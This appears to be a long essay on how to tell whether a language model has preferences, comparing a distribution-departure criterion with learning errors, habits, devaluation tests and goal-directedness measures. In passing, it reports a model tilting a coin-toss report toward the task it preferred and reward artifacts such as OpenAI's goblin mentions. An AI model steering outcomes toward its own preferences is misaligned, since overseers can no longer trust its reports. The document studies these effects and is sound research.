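Compounding explains how a small bias grows but not why Claude's bias was toward bliss. Alexander argues that training shaped a character. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be compassionate, curious and open-minded, and in his view the model filled in the rest of a personality that fits those traits, which turned out to be "kind of a hippie". This is the conditioning hypothesis applied to a personality. The spiritual talk would be unusual for the base model's average speaker but an accurate prediction of what this character would say. Bowman thought the account was about right. Fish agreed that two copies of a model might well go to an extreme, but he was surprised that they went so overwhelmingly to this one.

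Other explanations depend less on who is talking. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* considers three and ranks conversational dynamics as the most plausible. Each turn might make the exchange a little simpler, more confident, more about itself or harder to contradict, and the bliss state would be where that property peaks. The idea that "everything is one", for example, is very simple and hard to contradict. The second explanation is that the models prefer bliss, and the third is that they fall into it when they reach some limit of their abilities, for instance by confusing themselves with their identical partner.

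A reply to the post defended the second explanation. Anthropic had shown Claude transcripts of these conversations, and Claude described them as joyful and worth continuing. The post's author answered that calling a state joyful is different from steering toward it, and doubted that Claude understands much about why it behaves as it does. An explanation based on preference would also have to account for why the two instances don't spend their time on tasks Claude tends to choose, such as designing a cheap water filter for disaster areas.

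The later models make a purely conversational explanation hard to defend. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 each talked to a copy of themselves for 30 turns, but only Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss, so something about the model must have contributed. On the other hand, nearly all the models Anthropic describes eventually ran out of things to discuss, and the experiment gave them no way to stop. People usually leave after saying goodbye, so training text contains few examples of conversations that continue past repeated goodbyes. The setup probably forces most of these conversations to decay, and a model's training probably determines whether they decay into mantras, emoji or arguments about how to finish.

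It is still unknown which part of training causes the bliss state. Anthropic did not intend it, and Fish said in the interview that the company had hoped someone else would work out the cause once it published the finding. Bowman added that comparing Claude models helps little, because they differ in their original training text, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it. OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the outputs from training and the scores that each reward gave them. The same audit might work for conversations if Anthropic checked whether any of its rewards scored warm or spiritual replies above plainer replies to the same message.

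## Imperfect learning and the charge of triviality

OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward in training. Other systematic departures from the training distribution arise only because a model learned its training text imperfectly. No finite model matches its text exactly, and an error that consistently goes in the same direction is a systematic departure. The departure criterion is therefore trivial, because it implies that every language model ever built has preferences, including models so simple that nobody would say they prefer anything.

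### A word-pair counter

One of the simplest language models is a table of word pairs that records what percentage of the time one word follows another in the training text. If "sea" makes up 1 percent of the words that follow "the", the table gives "sea" a probability of 1 percent after every "the", whatever the rest of the passage is about.

Suppose a researcher tests this counter on 40 story openings that end in "the" and are typical of the training text. Thirty-six are set inland and four on ships.

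| | 36 inland openings | 4 openings on ships | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "sea" in the training text | 0.2% | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Counter's probability for "sea" | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Log-ratio | 1.61 | −2.10 | 0 |

The counter's overall rate is exactly right, but 36 of the 40 log-ratios are positive. The sign test for sea stories required only 30, or 32 after the correction for 200 settings, so the counter passes the test for a preference for the sea. It would also pass for deserts, courtrooms and anything else that is rare in most stories and common in a few, because a model that ignores context produces these things too often almost everywhere.

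The researcher could require the log-ratio to have the same sign in all 40 openings, and the four openings about ships would then rule out a preference for the sea. But some of the counter's errors never change sign. The counter doesn't track how long a sentence has been running, so suppose it has about a 5 percent chance of ending the sentence after each word. Its sentences then average 20 words, as they might in the training text, but 14.3 percent have three words or fewer. If only 2 percent of the real sentences are that short, the log-ratio for these short sentences is 1.96 on every subject.

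Nobody would conclude that the table likes short sentences. Ignoring small departures would not exclude this case, since the departure is larger than the 1.10 for sea stories. The argument for the criterion depends on errors in learning having no consistent direction, unlike the effects of a preference. The counter's errors do have a consistent direction, because they come from what a table of pairs cannot represent.

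### Steady errors in neural networks

A defender of the criterion could reply that large networks learn far better than a table. Checking this exactly requires the true probability of every sentence, which nobody knows for English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead trained a small network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the probability of any sentence in it. They then trained new networks on a million of those sentences, tested them on 500,000 fresh ones, and computed the log-ratio of the learned probability to the true one.

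The new networks gave genuine sentences too little probability. On average they had to, because the mean log-ratio over sentences drawn from the true distribution is minus the KL divergence, and so can't be positive. But nothing guaranteed the pattern of the errors. The shortfall was worst for rare sentences, and the missing probability did not go to common ones. LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, up to 30 times each, and found that the networks gave heavily damaged sentences too much probability. By the criterion, then, the networks prefer heavily damaged sentences to rare genuine ones. With 30 million training sentences, the shortfall shrank at first and then leveled off. The networks were small by present standards, but their task was easy because most of them were the same kind of network as the one that produced the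 language.

Even when a task has only one right answer, models can err toward common text. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. In a sentence about names that people "chanted" for security reasons, it decoded that word as "changed". When messages contained one unexpected word like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more predictable sentence more often than the right one.

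McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A model's reading of the coded letters is never quite certain, so its answer also depends on how common each candidate is. Suppose the letters favor "chanted" over "changed" by 19 to 1, but "changed" is 30 times as common in such a sentence. The odds are then 30 to 19 for "changed", the wrong word, which is a probability of 61 percent. A model that read the letters perfectly would not make this error. McCoy and colleagues tested assistants that had received further training, so they can't attribute the effect to prediction training alone, but their explanation would also apply to a base model.

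### Excess randomness and rare tokens

Better evidence about base models comes from comparing how random their text is with how well they predict human text. A model's entropy measures the randomness of its text and equals the loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its loss on human text. In the coin text with 70 percent heads, a model that gives "heads" a probability of 60 percent has an entropy of 0.673 and a loss of 0.632, so its output is too random. A model that gives "heads" 90 percent has an entropy of 0.325 and a loss of 0.765, so its output is too uniform.

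Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, short stories and computer programs and had it write the rest. The loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as a passage went on, but the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising above that level. In prose, the entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones.

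Averaged over the families, the gap was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model 140 times as large would have a gap 22 percent smaller in prose and 77 percent smaller in code. The prose gap shrank faster with size in the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Their exponent was about −0.13, which would make the gap 47 percent smaller for the same increase in size. Cao and colleagues suspect that these families benefited from cleaner text late in training, but their developers have not published the details. None of the models studied is at the frontier today.

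Their explanation starts from the fact that a few words make up much of any text, while a great many others hardly ever occur. Under a *power law*, the probability of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was close to 1 in the prose and 1.5 in the code, so rare tokens make up less of the code.

Cao and colleagues imagine a model even simpler than the word-pair counter. It stores a count of m training tokens and writes by drawing from them at random. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it has too little information to continue sensibly, so everything it writes after that is close to random. The chance of drawing such a token at any step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1) when m is large. With more data, some rare words occur again, but new words that occur only once also appear.

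Suppose the chance of an error starts at 0.1 percent per token, so that 63 percent of texts contain an error within the first 1,000 tokens. The effect of training on a thousand times as much data depends heavily on α.

| | Chance per token afterwards | Texts that go wrong within 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.1, as in prose | 0.053% | 41% |
| α = 1.5, as in code | 0.010% | 10% |

Real networks use context and don't draw words at random, but Cao and colleagues expect the same reasoning to hold for ideas, since a larger body of text always contains new ones that come up only once. The predicted exponents are fairly close to the measured ones, but three collections of text provide only weak confirmation, and for Wikipedia the formula predicts that the gap grows slightly with size. Cao and colleagues also prove that one could close the gap without raising the loss, by adjusting each token's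 probability according to how random the text after it would be. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every step.

Whatever its cause, the excess entropy appeared in all four families and all three kinds of text. This error in base models is therefore as consistent as the criterion requires, but it suggests a "preference" for rambling that nobody would take seriously.

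### A utility function for any behavior

Another charge of triviality is that every behavior fits some utility function. A rock maximizes a function that gives the highest score to lying still. The departure criterion doesn't have this problem, because a perfect predictor also maximizes some function but doesn't depart from the training distribution. The problem does arise when someone also claims to know what a departing model is trying to achieve.

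Porby's *FAQ* answers this charge by asking whether a function that values only states of the world, whatever the input, would also fit. No such function fits the predictor of both chess and antichess. An observer who insisted on one would find the predictor incoherent, even though it consistently outputs what each game calls for. As an exception, Porby allows that if all people shared some value, a predictor of all human writing might have that value in every context.

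On this answer, the claim that a system has preferences about the world can be false, but we still can't tell which preferences a system has if it also makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function scores what the agent might do in each situation, and a *planner* turns the reward function into behavior, including the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the given behavior regardless. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if we already know what it would do in every situation.

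The model that sets 15 percent of its stories at sea, instead of the expected 5 percent, therefore fits three accounts that all predict the same stories. It could favor the sea and act on that preference competently. It could be indifferent but have a learning error that adds sea stories. Or it could dislike the sea and reliably do the opposite of what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring simple explanations doesn't rule out the account in which the model dislikes the sea, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the description, and reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the shortest descriptions are also useless, such as one that combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does with a planner that always takes the highest reward. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to be longer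 because it must specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. This last argument is informal, and the formal results assume a reasonable programming language for writing the descriptions.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observing behavior. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

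The departure criterion assumes that a model without preferences would predict perfectly, so it attributes every steady difference from the training distribution to preference and none to error. This assumption is plainly wrong for the word-pair counter. Economists make a similar assumption when they infer people's preferences from their choices by supposing that they choose rationally.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to someone who can observe only behavior. People who study language models can sometimes inspect the training text, train the model on more of it, or compare the model with one trained differently. With that information, they could add requirements to the criterion to separate errors from preferences.

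### Surviving more data and scale

If a departure is only a learning error, it should shrink as the model learns better. A defender of the test could therefore count only departures that survive more training data and a larger model. This would exclude accidents of small samples. If "sea" happened to follow three of the first hundred occurrences of "the", the counter would at first give it a probability of 3 percent, then approach the correct 1 percent as the text grew.

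The entropy result shows that this requirement does not work as a general fix. In prose, most of the excess entropy remains after a 10-fold or 100-fold increase in size, so some learning errors last about as long as a preference would. The counter keeps producing short sentences however much data it gets, because its table covers only pairs. A table of longer sequences would reduce that error, but no one can tell from the error's persistence alone whether a better design would remove it.

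### Content instead of frequency

A defender could instead exclude any departure that a rule about frequency explains, which removes excess entropy, the shortfall in rare sentences, and sharpening. A researcher can check for such a rule by comparing the sea with settings that are equally common in the reference distribution. Suppose sea, desert and mountain stories each make up 5 percent of that distribution. A model that writes 15, 14 and 16 percent favors uncommon settings in general, while one that writes 15, 4 and 5 percent favors the sea.

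The counter's short sentences still meet the requirement, since "three words or fewer" describes the sentences without referring to how common they are. Some effects of frequency can also be mistaken for effects of content. McCoy and colleagues had models count the words in lists, and accuracy often jumped when the answer was a multiple of ten. This could reflect a fondness for round numbers or the fact that people write 30 much more often than 29, and few numbers that aren't round are common enough for a fair comparison. The requirement also rejects some possible preferences, because a writer can like obscure words for being obscure.

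### Exceeding the error of a matched base model

A matched base model has the same design, size and original training text as the model under test, but not the further training. If the base model's log-ratio for sea stories is 0.3, the fine-tuned model's must be clearly higher to pass the test. Comparing the two models removes every error they share. It also removes any departure the word-pair counter shows, since a second counter built from the same text would be an identical table.

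The researcher needs human text for this comparison as well as the base model, because a fine-tuned model can depart from the base model only by correcting its error. Suppose 10 percent of human stories written in reply to a request take place at sea, while the base model sets 5 percent there and the fine-tuned model 10 percent. The fine-tuned model differs from the base model by a log ratio of 0.69, but it matches the human rate. Cao and colleagues found a partial case of this. Training base models to follow instructions lowered their excess entropy, in the largest models too far. It also raised the loss on human text, so the models had not simply become better predictors.

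The comparison wrongly counts any side effect of further training as a preference, including the push toward capitalized word fragments that Kocher and colleagues found. It also means that a base model can never count as having a preference. Training several base models on the same text from different random starting points would not solve this. If all of them showed the departure, a researcher could attribute it to the text or the training method, and if only one did, she could attribute it to chance.

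### Appearing in new contexts

The test excludes errors tied to one kind of request if it requires a departure to appear in contexts unlike the training text. For example, GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages in the three most common alphabet ciphers and fewer than 3 percent in each of the others. That weakness is specific to rare ciphers, so we can't infer from it how the model writes a story.

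General learning errors pass this test easily. McCoy and colleagues tried five models on five tasks, including reversing a list of words and translating into Pig Latin. In all but two of the model-task combinations, the models did significantly better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. The counter writes too many short sentences on every subject because the subject has no effect on it. The requirement also rejects narrow preferences. Some people want coffee only at breakfast, and a model might favor the sea only in ghost stories.

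For a strong predictor, the test is more informative the further the new contexts are from the training text. Porby expects behavior there to become noise, perhaps with isolated regions where the output resembles an agent's, but without a goal shared across those regions. A consistent push toward the sea across many such contexts would be hard to explain as ordinary prediction. It could still be a crude error like the counter's, so the researcher would have to check that the model was responding to the context in other ways.

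### Requiring all four

A strict researcher could demand that a departure meet every requirement at once.

| Departure | Survives more data or scale | Not explained by frequency | Exceeds a matched base model | Appears in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counter's short sentences | Yes, with more data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Excess entropy of base models | Mostly, in prose | No | No | Yes |
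| GPT-5.4's goblins | Probably | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |

Together, the four requirements answer the charge of triviality fairly well if a departure is only evidence of a preference. In the earlier calculation, a departure that was common even without the preference raised the chance that a model had it only from 10 to 14 percent. Suppose the requirements cut the share of models that pass from 90 to 45 percent among those with the preference, and from 60 to 5 percent among those without it. A departure that meets them then raises the chance from 10 to 50 percent.

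If a preference consists in a departure from the training distribution, the repairs are harder to justify, because anyone who excludes the counter's short sentences as errors is already relying on some other idea of preference. Anyone using that idea must also decide whether the goblins reflect a preference. They probably meet all four requirements, and they are explained by a reward for a playful personality, not by imperfect learning of human text. To decide whether they are more than a habit, a researcher would need other evidence, such as whether the model mentions goblins less often when doing so has bad consequences.

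## Telling a preference from a habit

A habit can meet the departure criterion without being a preference. Suppose a lecturer says "basically" 40 times an hour, while her colleagues say it four times. The log-ratio is 2.3, and it stays positive whatever subject she teaches. She speaks English well, so the excess isn't a learning error. Her tic therefore meets the criterion, but she doesn't want to say the word. She winces when she hears it on a recording, and she would never rearrange a sentence to fit it in.

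A model that consistently mentions goblins or writes sea stories more often than expected could have the same kind of habit. Psychologists faced a similar question about rats, which also can't explain why they do something, and found a way to answer it by experiment.

### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat might press a lever because it wants food and expects the press to bring it. Or it might press without expecting food, because past rewards have tied the movement to the sight of the lever. Both kinds of rat behave alike until they no longer want the food.

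Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this difference in two experiments.

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind, which arrived whether they pressed or not.
2. They gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
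3. They let both groups press the lever again, but the lever no longer delivered anything.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats, so the pressing seems to have been at least partly to get that food.

The third step is essential because, if the lever had still delivered the spoiled food, even a purely habitual rat could have learned from the unpleasant results to stop pressing. With no food arriving, a rat could respond to the change only by combining what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the food. The control group shows that acquiring an aversion did not by itself cause the drop, and later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

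The method is called *outcome devaluation*. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of research on rats in mazes, describes its usual form, in which the experimenter pairs the food with an injection of lithium chloride that makes the animal ill. If the animal later behaves as it did before, psychologists classify the behavior as a habit.

The same behavior can be goal-directed in one animal and habitual in another. Dickinson later concluded that the difference depends on training, and that the amount of training matters less than what the animal experiences during it. A rat that presses a lever steadily for a long time no longer finds out what happens when it presses less, and its pressing can then become independent of the food's value.

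Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, found something similar in three- and four-year-olds. The children learned two actions, each of which played clips from a different cartoon, and then saw so much of one cartoon that it lost its appeal. Children who had practiced both actions side by side favored the action that played the other cartoon, while those who had practiced each action separately used both equally.

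Reinforcement learning could conceivably produce habits in a language model in the same way. Once every story a model writes in training ends in a wedding, as in OpenAI's accident with the positivity score, the model no longer gets rewards for other endings to compare with. A base model never gets such a comparison, because its predictions don't affect its training text. But networks and rats learn by different mechanisms, so this is only a reason to run the test on models.

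An animal can also fail the test while pursuing a goal. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats received lithium chloride, which makes them ill, immediately after drinking the solution. Others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

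In a follow-up experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test cut back on the first action too. Balleine and colleagues infer that an animal may have to experience the food's new value before that value affects the earlier steps toward getting the food. A rat that keeps pulling the chain may therefore still be trying to get sugar, because it hasn't yet discovered that it no longer likes sugar.

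### Three demands on a model

A rat's lever press is separate from the food it produces, but when a model writes a story about the sea, the story is both the action and the outcome. If a model wanted only to have the sea in its own text, writing the story would achieve that, and nothing that happened to the story afterwards would make the writing pointless. To run a devaluation test, a researcher has to propose some further outcome, for example that the model writes sea stories so that people will read about the sea. Three predictions follow from this hypothesis that do not follow from a mere habit of writing sea stories.

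A model that prefers stories about the sea should also pursue that outcome by *new means*. If it can only choose a story's cover picture or brief another writer, it should still favor the sea. Training must not already have rewarded these new means, because they might then be habits too.

A model with a preference should also *do extra work* to satisfy it, as mink did when they pushed open weighted doors to reach a pool. The researcher could make the model complete an additional task before each sea story, and increase the work until the model switches to another setting. Extra work is a better test than a penalty, since the lecturer might go on saying "basically" out of habit even if a friend fined her for it.

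Finally, it should *change course when its output will not bring about the outcome*. Suppose a notice in the prompt states that an editor will replace every sea story with a farm story before anyone reads it. Writing about the sea would then not get anyone to read about it. For comparison, the researcher would put a notice about desert stories in other prompts, which serves the same purpose as Adams and Dickinson's free food. The figures below are invented, and the reference distribution contains 5 percent sea stories in every case.

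| Share of stories set at sea | No notice | Editor replaces desert stories | Editor replaces sea stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflexible model | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Flexible model | 15% | 15% | 5% |

The inflexible model meets the departure criterion better than the flexible one, because the criterion requires a departure to persist across contexts. Its log-ratio is 1.10 under all three conditions, whereas the flexible model's falls to 0 when sea stories can't reach anyone. But the inflexible model's departure looks like a habit because it persists even where it can no longer achieve anything, while the flexible model behaves as if it were writing for readers. A researcher therefore has to distinguish contexts where the supposed goal can still be achieved from those where it can't.

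The test could mislead in two ways. A model might read the notice as a polite request to avoid the sea, so the researcher should add a version in which the editor replaces only other writers' sea stories. The inflexible model might have overlooked the notice or not believed it, much as a rat may not yet have learned that it dislikes the sugar. Asking the model what readers will receive would at least show whether it had understood the notice.

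### What experiments have tried so far

The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closest to a test of new means, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write whichever side of the coin led to its favored task. A habit of writing one word can't explain this, since the word changed depending on which side led to that task. The conditioning hypothesis could still explain it.

The wedding stories also reached the same ending in different ways. But training had rewarded any way of reaching a cheerful ending, so these could be several habits that lead to the same result.

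The studies of goblins, "delve" and the bliss conversations recorded how often the content appeared and looked for its causes. They did not measure how much work a model would do to include it, or whether the model would still include it when doing so could serve no purpose. OpenAI's instruction to suppress goblins in Codex forbids the word, which doesn't distinguish a habit from a preference because a model could comply in either case. Research on whether a model's stated favorites affect its performance is also relevant to how much effort it will make, but that research starts from choices between options instead of departures from the training distribution.

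### Philosophers on the two models

On a *dispositional* account, preferring the sea means being disposed to choose it. The inflexible and flexible models then both have a preference, which makes this account the closest to the departure criterion. The obvious objection is that the lecturer is disposed to say "basically" but doesn't prefer to.

A defender can reply by adopting Guala's narrower kind of disposition, which depends on belief. The inflexible model lacks this disposition, because it writes just as many sea stories after being told that nobody will read them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. Both approaches exclude simple tics, but under either one, a log-ratio alone would no longer establish a preference.

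*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behavior is well explained by the hypothesis that it does (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* recommends Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* as a guide to applying such ideas to language models.

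An interpretationist would probably credit the flexible model with wanting people to read about the sea, because that explains both why it usually writes so many sea stories and why it writes fewer after the notice. The same hypothesis wrongly predicts a drop for the inflexible model. The hypothesis that training made sea stories more likely predicts that model's behavior better, without mentioning a desire. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that thinking about hardware or network layers hardly helps someone trying to get useful answers from a model. That may be right for ordinary conversation, but OpenAI got much better at predicting where goblins would appear once it knew which reward had favored them.

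Interpretationists have trouble avoiding attributing attitudes too freely. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures could have attitudes on this view. Interpretationism also faces the objection that some goal fits any behavior. The inflexible model, for example, could be interpreted as wanting readers for its sea stories and being convinced that every editor's notice is a lie. Wilder's answer is to judge a system by what it ought to believe given its information, although he grants that people never fully meet such standards either.

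A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block is harder to answer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes his imagined machine, which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Block meant it as an objection to the Turing test, but it is also a problem for interpretationism. If the database contained the flexible model's replies, the machine would behave exactly like that model. An interpretationist would then have to either say that the machine wants people to read about the sea or add a requirement about what goes on inside a system.

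On *representational* accounts, the flexible model has a preference only if an internal state represents the outcome, such as readers receiving a sea story, and helps produce the behavior. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers test claims of this type about grammar. The researchers find the internal activity that carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural, remove it, and check whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. Removing a state that represents what readers receive could similarly show whether the flexible model's choice of setting depends on that state. The inflexible model might have no such state, or might have one that doesn't affect its stories.

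Even a successful intervention would not show that the state was a desire. A model needs some representation of the sea to write about it at all, and the same representation would be active in a story it wrote reluctantly. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions on other grounds whether researchers can identify beliefs and desires by applying current tools to a model's internal states, and proposes starting from the system's behavior. Millière and Buckner also report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested published methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and found that methods that had learned to detect true statements did worse than chance on their negations. Methods for detecting desires could easily pick up a superficial feature too.

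Some accounts of desire require more than one represented goal. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal. To have desires, the system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and learn a coherent set of them. He finds that most agents built from language models fall short because designers specify their goals. Designers would not have specified an accidental fondness for the sea, but it would still have to fit with the model's other goals to count as one of its desires.

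*Skeptics* deny that either model has a preference. Some think that ascribing attitudes to a language model is a category error. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Fictionalists take a milder position and treat talk of a model's wants as a useful pretense. Skeptics see the drop after the editor's notice as just another pattern in the text.

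Skepticism about preferences in language models is weakest when it relies on how developers trained the model. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can do nothing but predict tokens because its initial training rewarded prediction. Later training rewards other things, and in any case the task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favored animals that left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that a rat pressing a lever wants offspring rather than food. Rejecting the inference removes one argument against preferences in language models but doesn't provide evidence for them.

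Cappelen and Dever, whose work Millière and Buckner also discuss, reject skepticism altogether. They start from the everyday observation that language models answer questions, and argue that answering presupposes a network of beliefs and intentions. Even if they are right, the sea stories might not reflect any of those intentions, just as a person with many desires can have a verbal tic that reflects none of them.

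### Scoring the pursuit of a goal

Interpretationism also allows measurement, since one can calculate how well a goal predicts behavior. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this for a mouse that is equally likely to see cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. They assign a value of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

A mouse that wants the cheese but makes mistakes should choose each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures its competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β increases it goes toward the cheese more often. MacDermott and colleagues find the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves. They then average the log probability that this prediction gives to those moves, and subtract the same average for random movement.

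For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best β is ln 2 and the averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so the score is 0.19. The same method gives the other scores below, which are listed beside each mouse's KL divergence from random movement.

| Behavior of the mouse | Distance from random movement | Goal-directedness toward cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
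| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always to the right | 0.69 | 0 |

The score equals the distance from random movement minus the part that the goal fails to explain. A mouse that always turns right is as far from random movement as possible, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Wanting cheese explains none of its movement, so it scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the measure detects any non-accidental relation to the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random results a negative score would distinguish the two.

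They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A related definition by Kenton and colleagues depends on what a system would do if its influence changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) restates it informally as the idea that agents would adapt their behavior if they were aware that their decisions influenced the world differently. The editor's notice tests whether a model adapts in this way.

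### Replacing random choice with the training data

MacDermott and colleagues use uniform random choice as their baseline, whereas the departure criterion uses a reference distribution derived from text. Their calculation could use that distribution instead. A goal-directed model would then be predicted to choose each option with its reference probability multiplied by exp(β × value), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues derived the same form for training with a KL penalty.

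We can apply this to the two models by giving a value of 1 to each sea story that reaches a reader and 0 to everything else. Suppose half the prompts have no notice and half have the notice about sea stories. When the editor replaces every sea story, no story has value, so we predict the reference rate of 5 percent for a goal-directed model.

| | Average distance from the reference | Part explained by the goal |
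|---|---|---|
| Inflexible model | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Flexible model | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The inflexible model is twice as far from the reference as the flexible model, but the goal explains only half of that distance, while it explains all of the flexible model's. A larger departure can thus be weaker evidence of a goal. The goal explains some of the inflexible model's departure only because a habit and a goal produce the same stories when there is no notice.

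### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead ask whether a system is better described by a rule linking inputs to outputs or by a goal it pursues. They call it a *device* if the rule is the better description and an *agent* if the goal is. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as wanting to win, since its rule is a vast list of numbers. Following Dennett, they place a thermostat on the border, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

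Orseau and colleagues' experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing four colored balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. It might follow the walls, for example. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The researchers calculate how probable the observed path is under all the device rules together and under all the goals together. They start from even odds and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the triangle is an agent. They also allow an agent to switch goals, as people do, provided it does so rarely.

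The method would compare two explanations of the sea stories. If the model has a habit, it would still set 15 percent of its stories at sea after the editor's notice, and if it has a goal, it would set 5 percent there. If 15 of 100 stories written after the notice were set at sea, that result would be about 1,100 times as probable under the habit as under the goal. Without the notice, both explanations predict 15 percent, so no number of stories could decide between them. Departures from the training distribution have the same limitation when they are measured only under ordinary conditions.

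### Recent tests on language models

Later behavioral studies, including *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), assess a model's actions against a candidate goal, often by comparing them with the best possible policy. A poor result is ambiguous, because the model might be pursuing the goal without the skill to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins with ordinary capability tests, then changes the layout of a grid world while keeping the task equally difficult. Mirroring a maze would be one such change, and an agent that got through the original by habitually turning right would do badly in the mirrored version.

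The study also places the agent in environments with several goals and checks whether information about the goal can be read from its internal activity before and after it reasons. Combining behavioral and representational evidence in this way can help explain a failure that behavior alone leaves ambiguous. However, the researchers give the agent its task, whereas someone studying an unexplained departure has to guess the goal first.

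People can disagree about the result because they have to guess which goal to test for. The mouse that always turns right scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, but it would get the highest possible score for the goal of ending up on the right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition and also finds problems with looking for goals inside a model. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

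That conclusion seems too strong for a comparison between two stated hypotheses. If a researcher specifies the goal, the habit and the notices before she sees any stories, anyone can check which hypothesis better predicted the stories. Another researcher could still propose a different goal that fits the same stories, and they would then need a new notice for which their hypotheses predict different stories.

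## Goal-directed behavior that leaves no departure

A researcher can try the editor's notice only after she has found a departure to explain. But a model can pursue a goal without departing from its reference distribution. It can also depart where nobody looks, or in a form nobody can interpret.

Such cases make a negative result less informative. Suppose again that a model has a 10 percent chance of having a certain preference, and that 90 percent of models with the preference show a departure, compared with 5 percent of models without it. Finding no departure then lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If half of the departures go undetected, so that researchers find one in only 45 percent of the models with the preference, the chance falls only to 6 percent.

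### Copying a player who wants to win

Suppose a chess player has two sensible moves and plays the winning one 80 percent of the time. A model that has learned her play perfectly also gives that move a probability of 80 percent. If it matches her in every position, every log-ratio is zero, and so is the KL divergence. The model still plays to win, and it would beat anyone she would beat.

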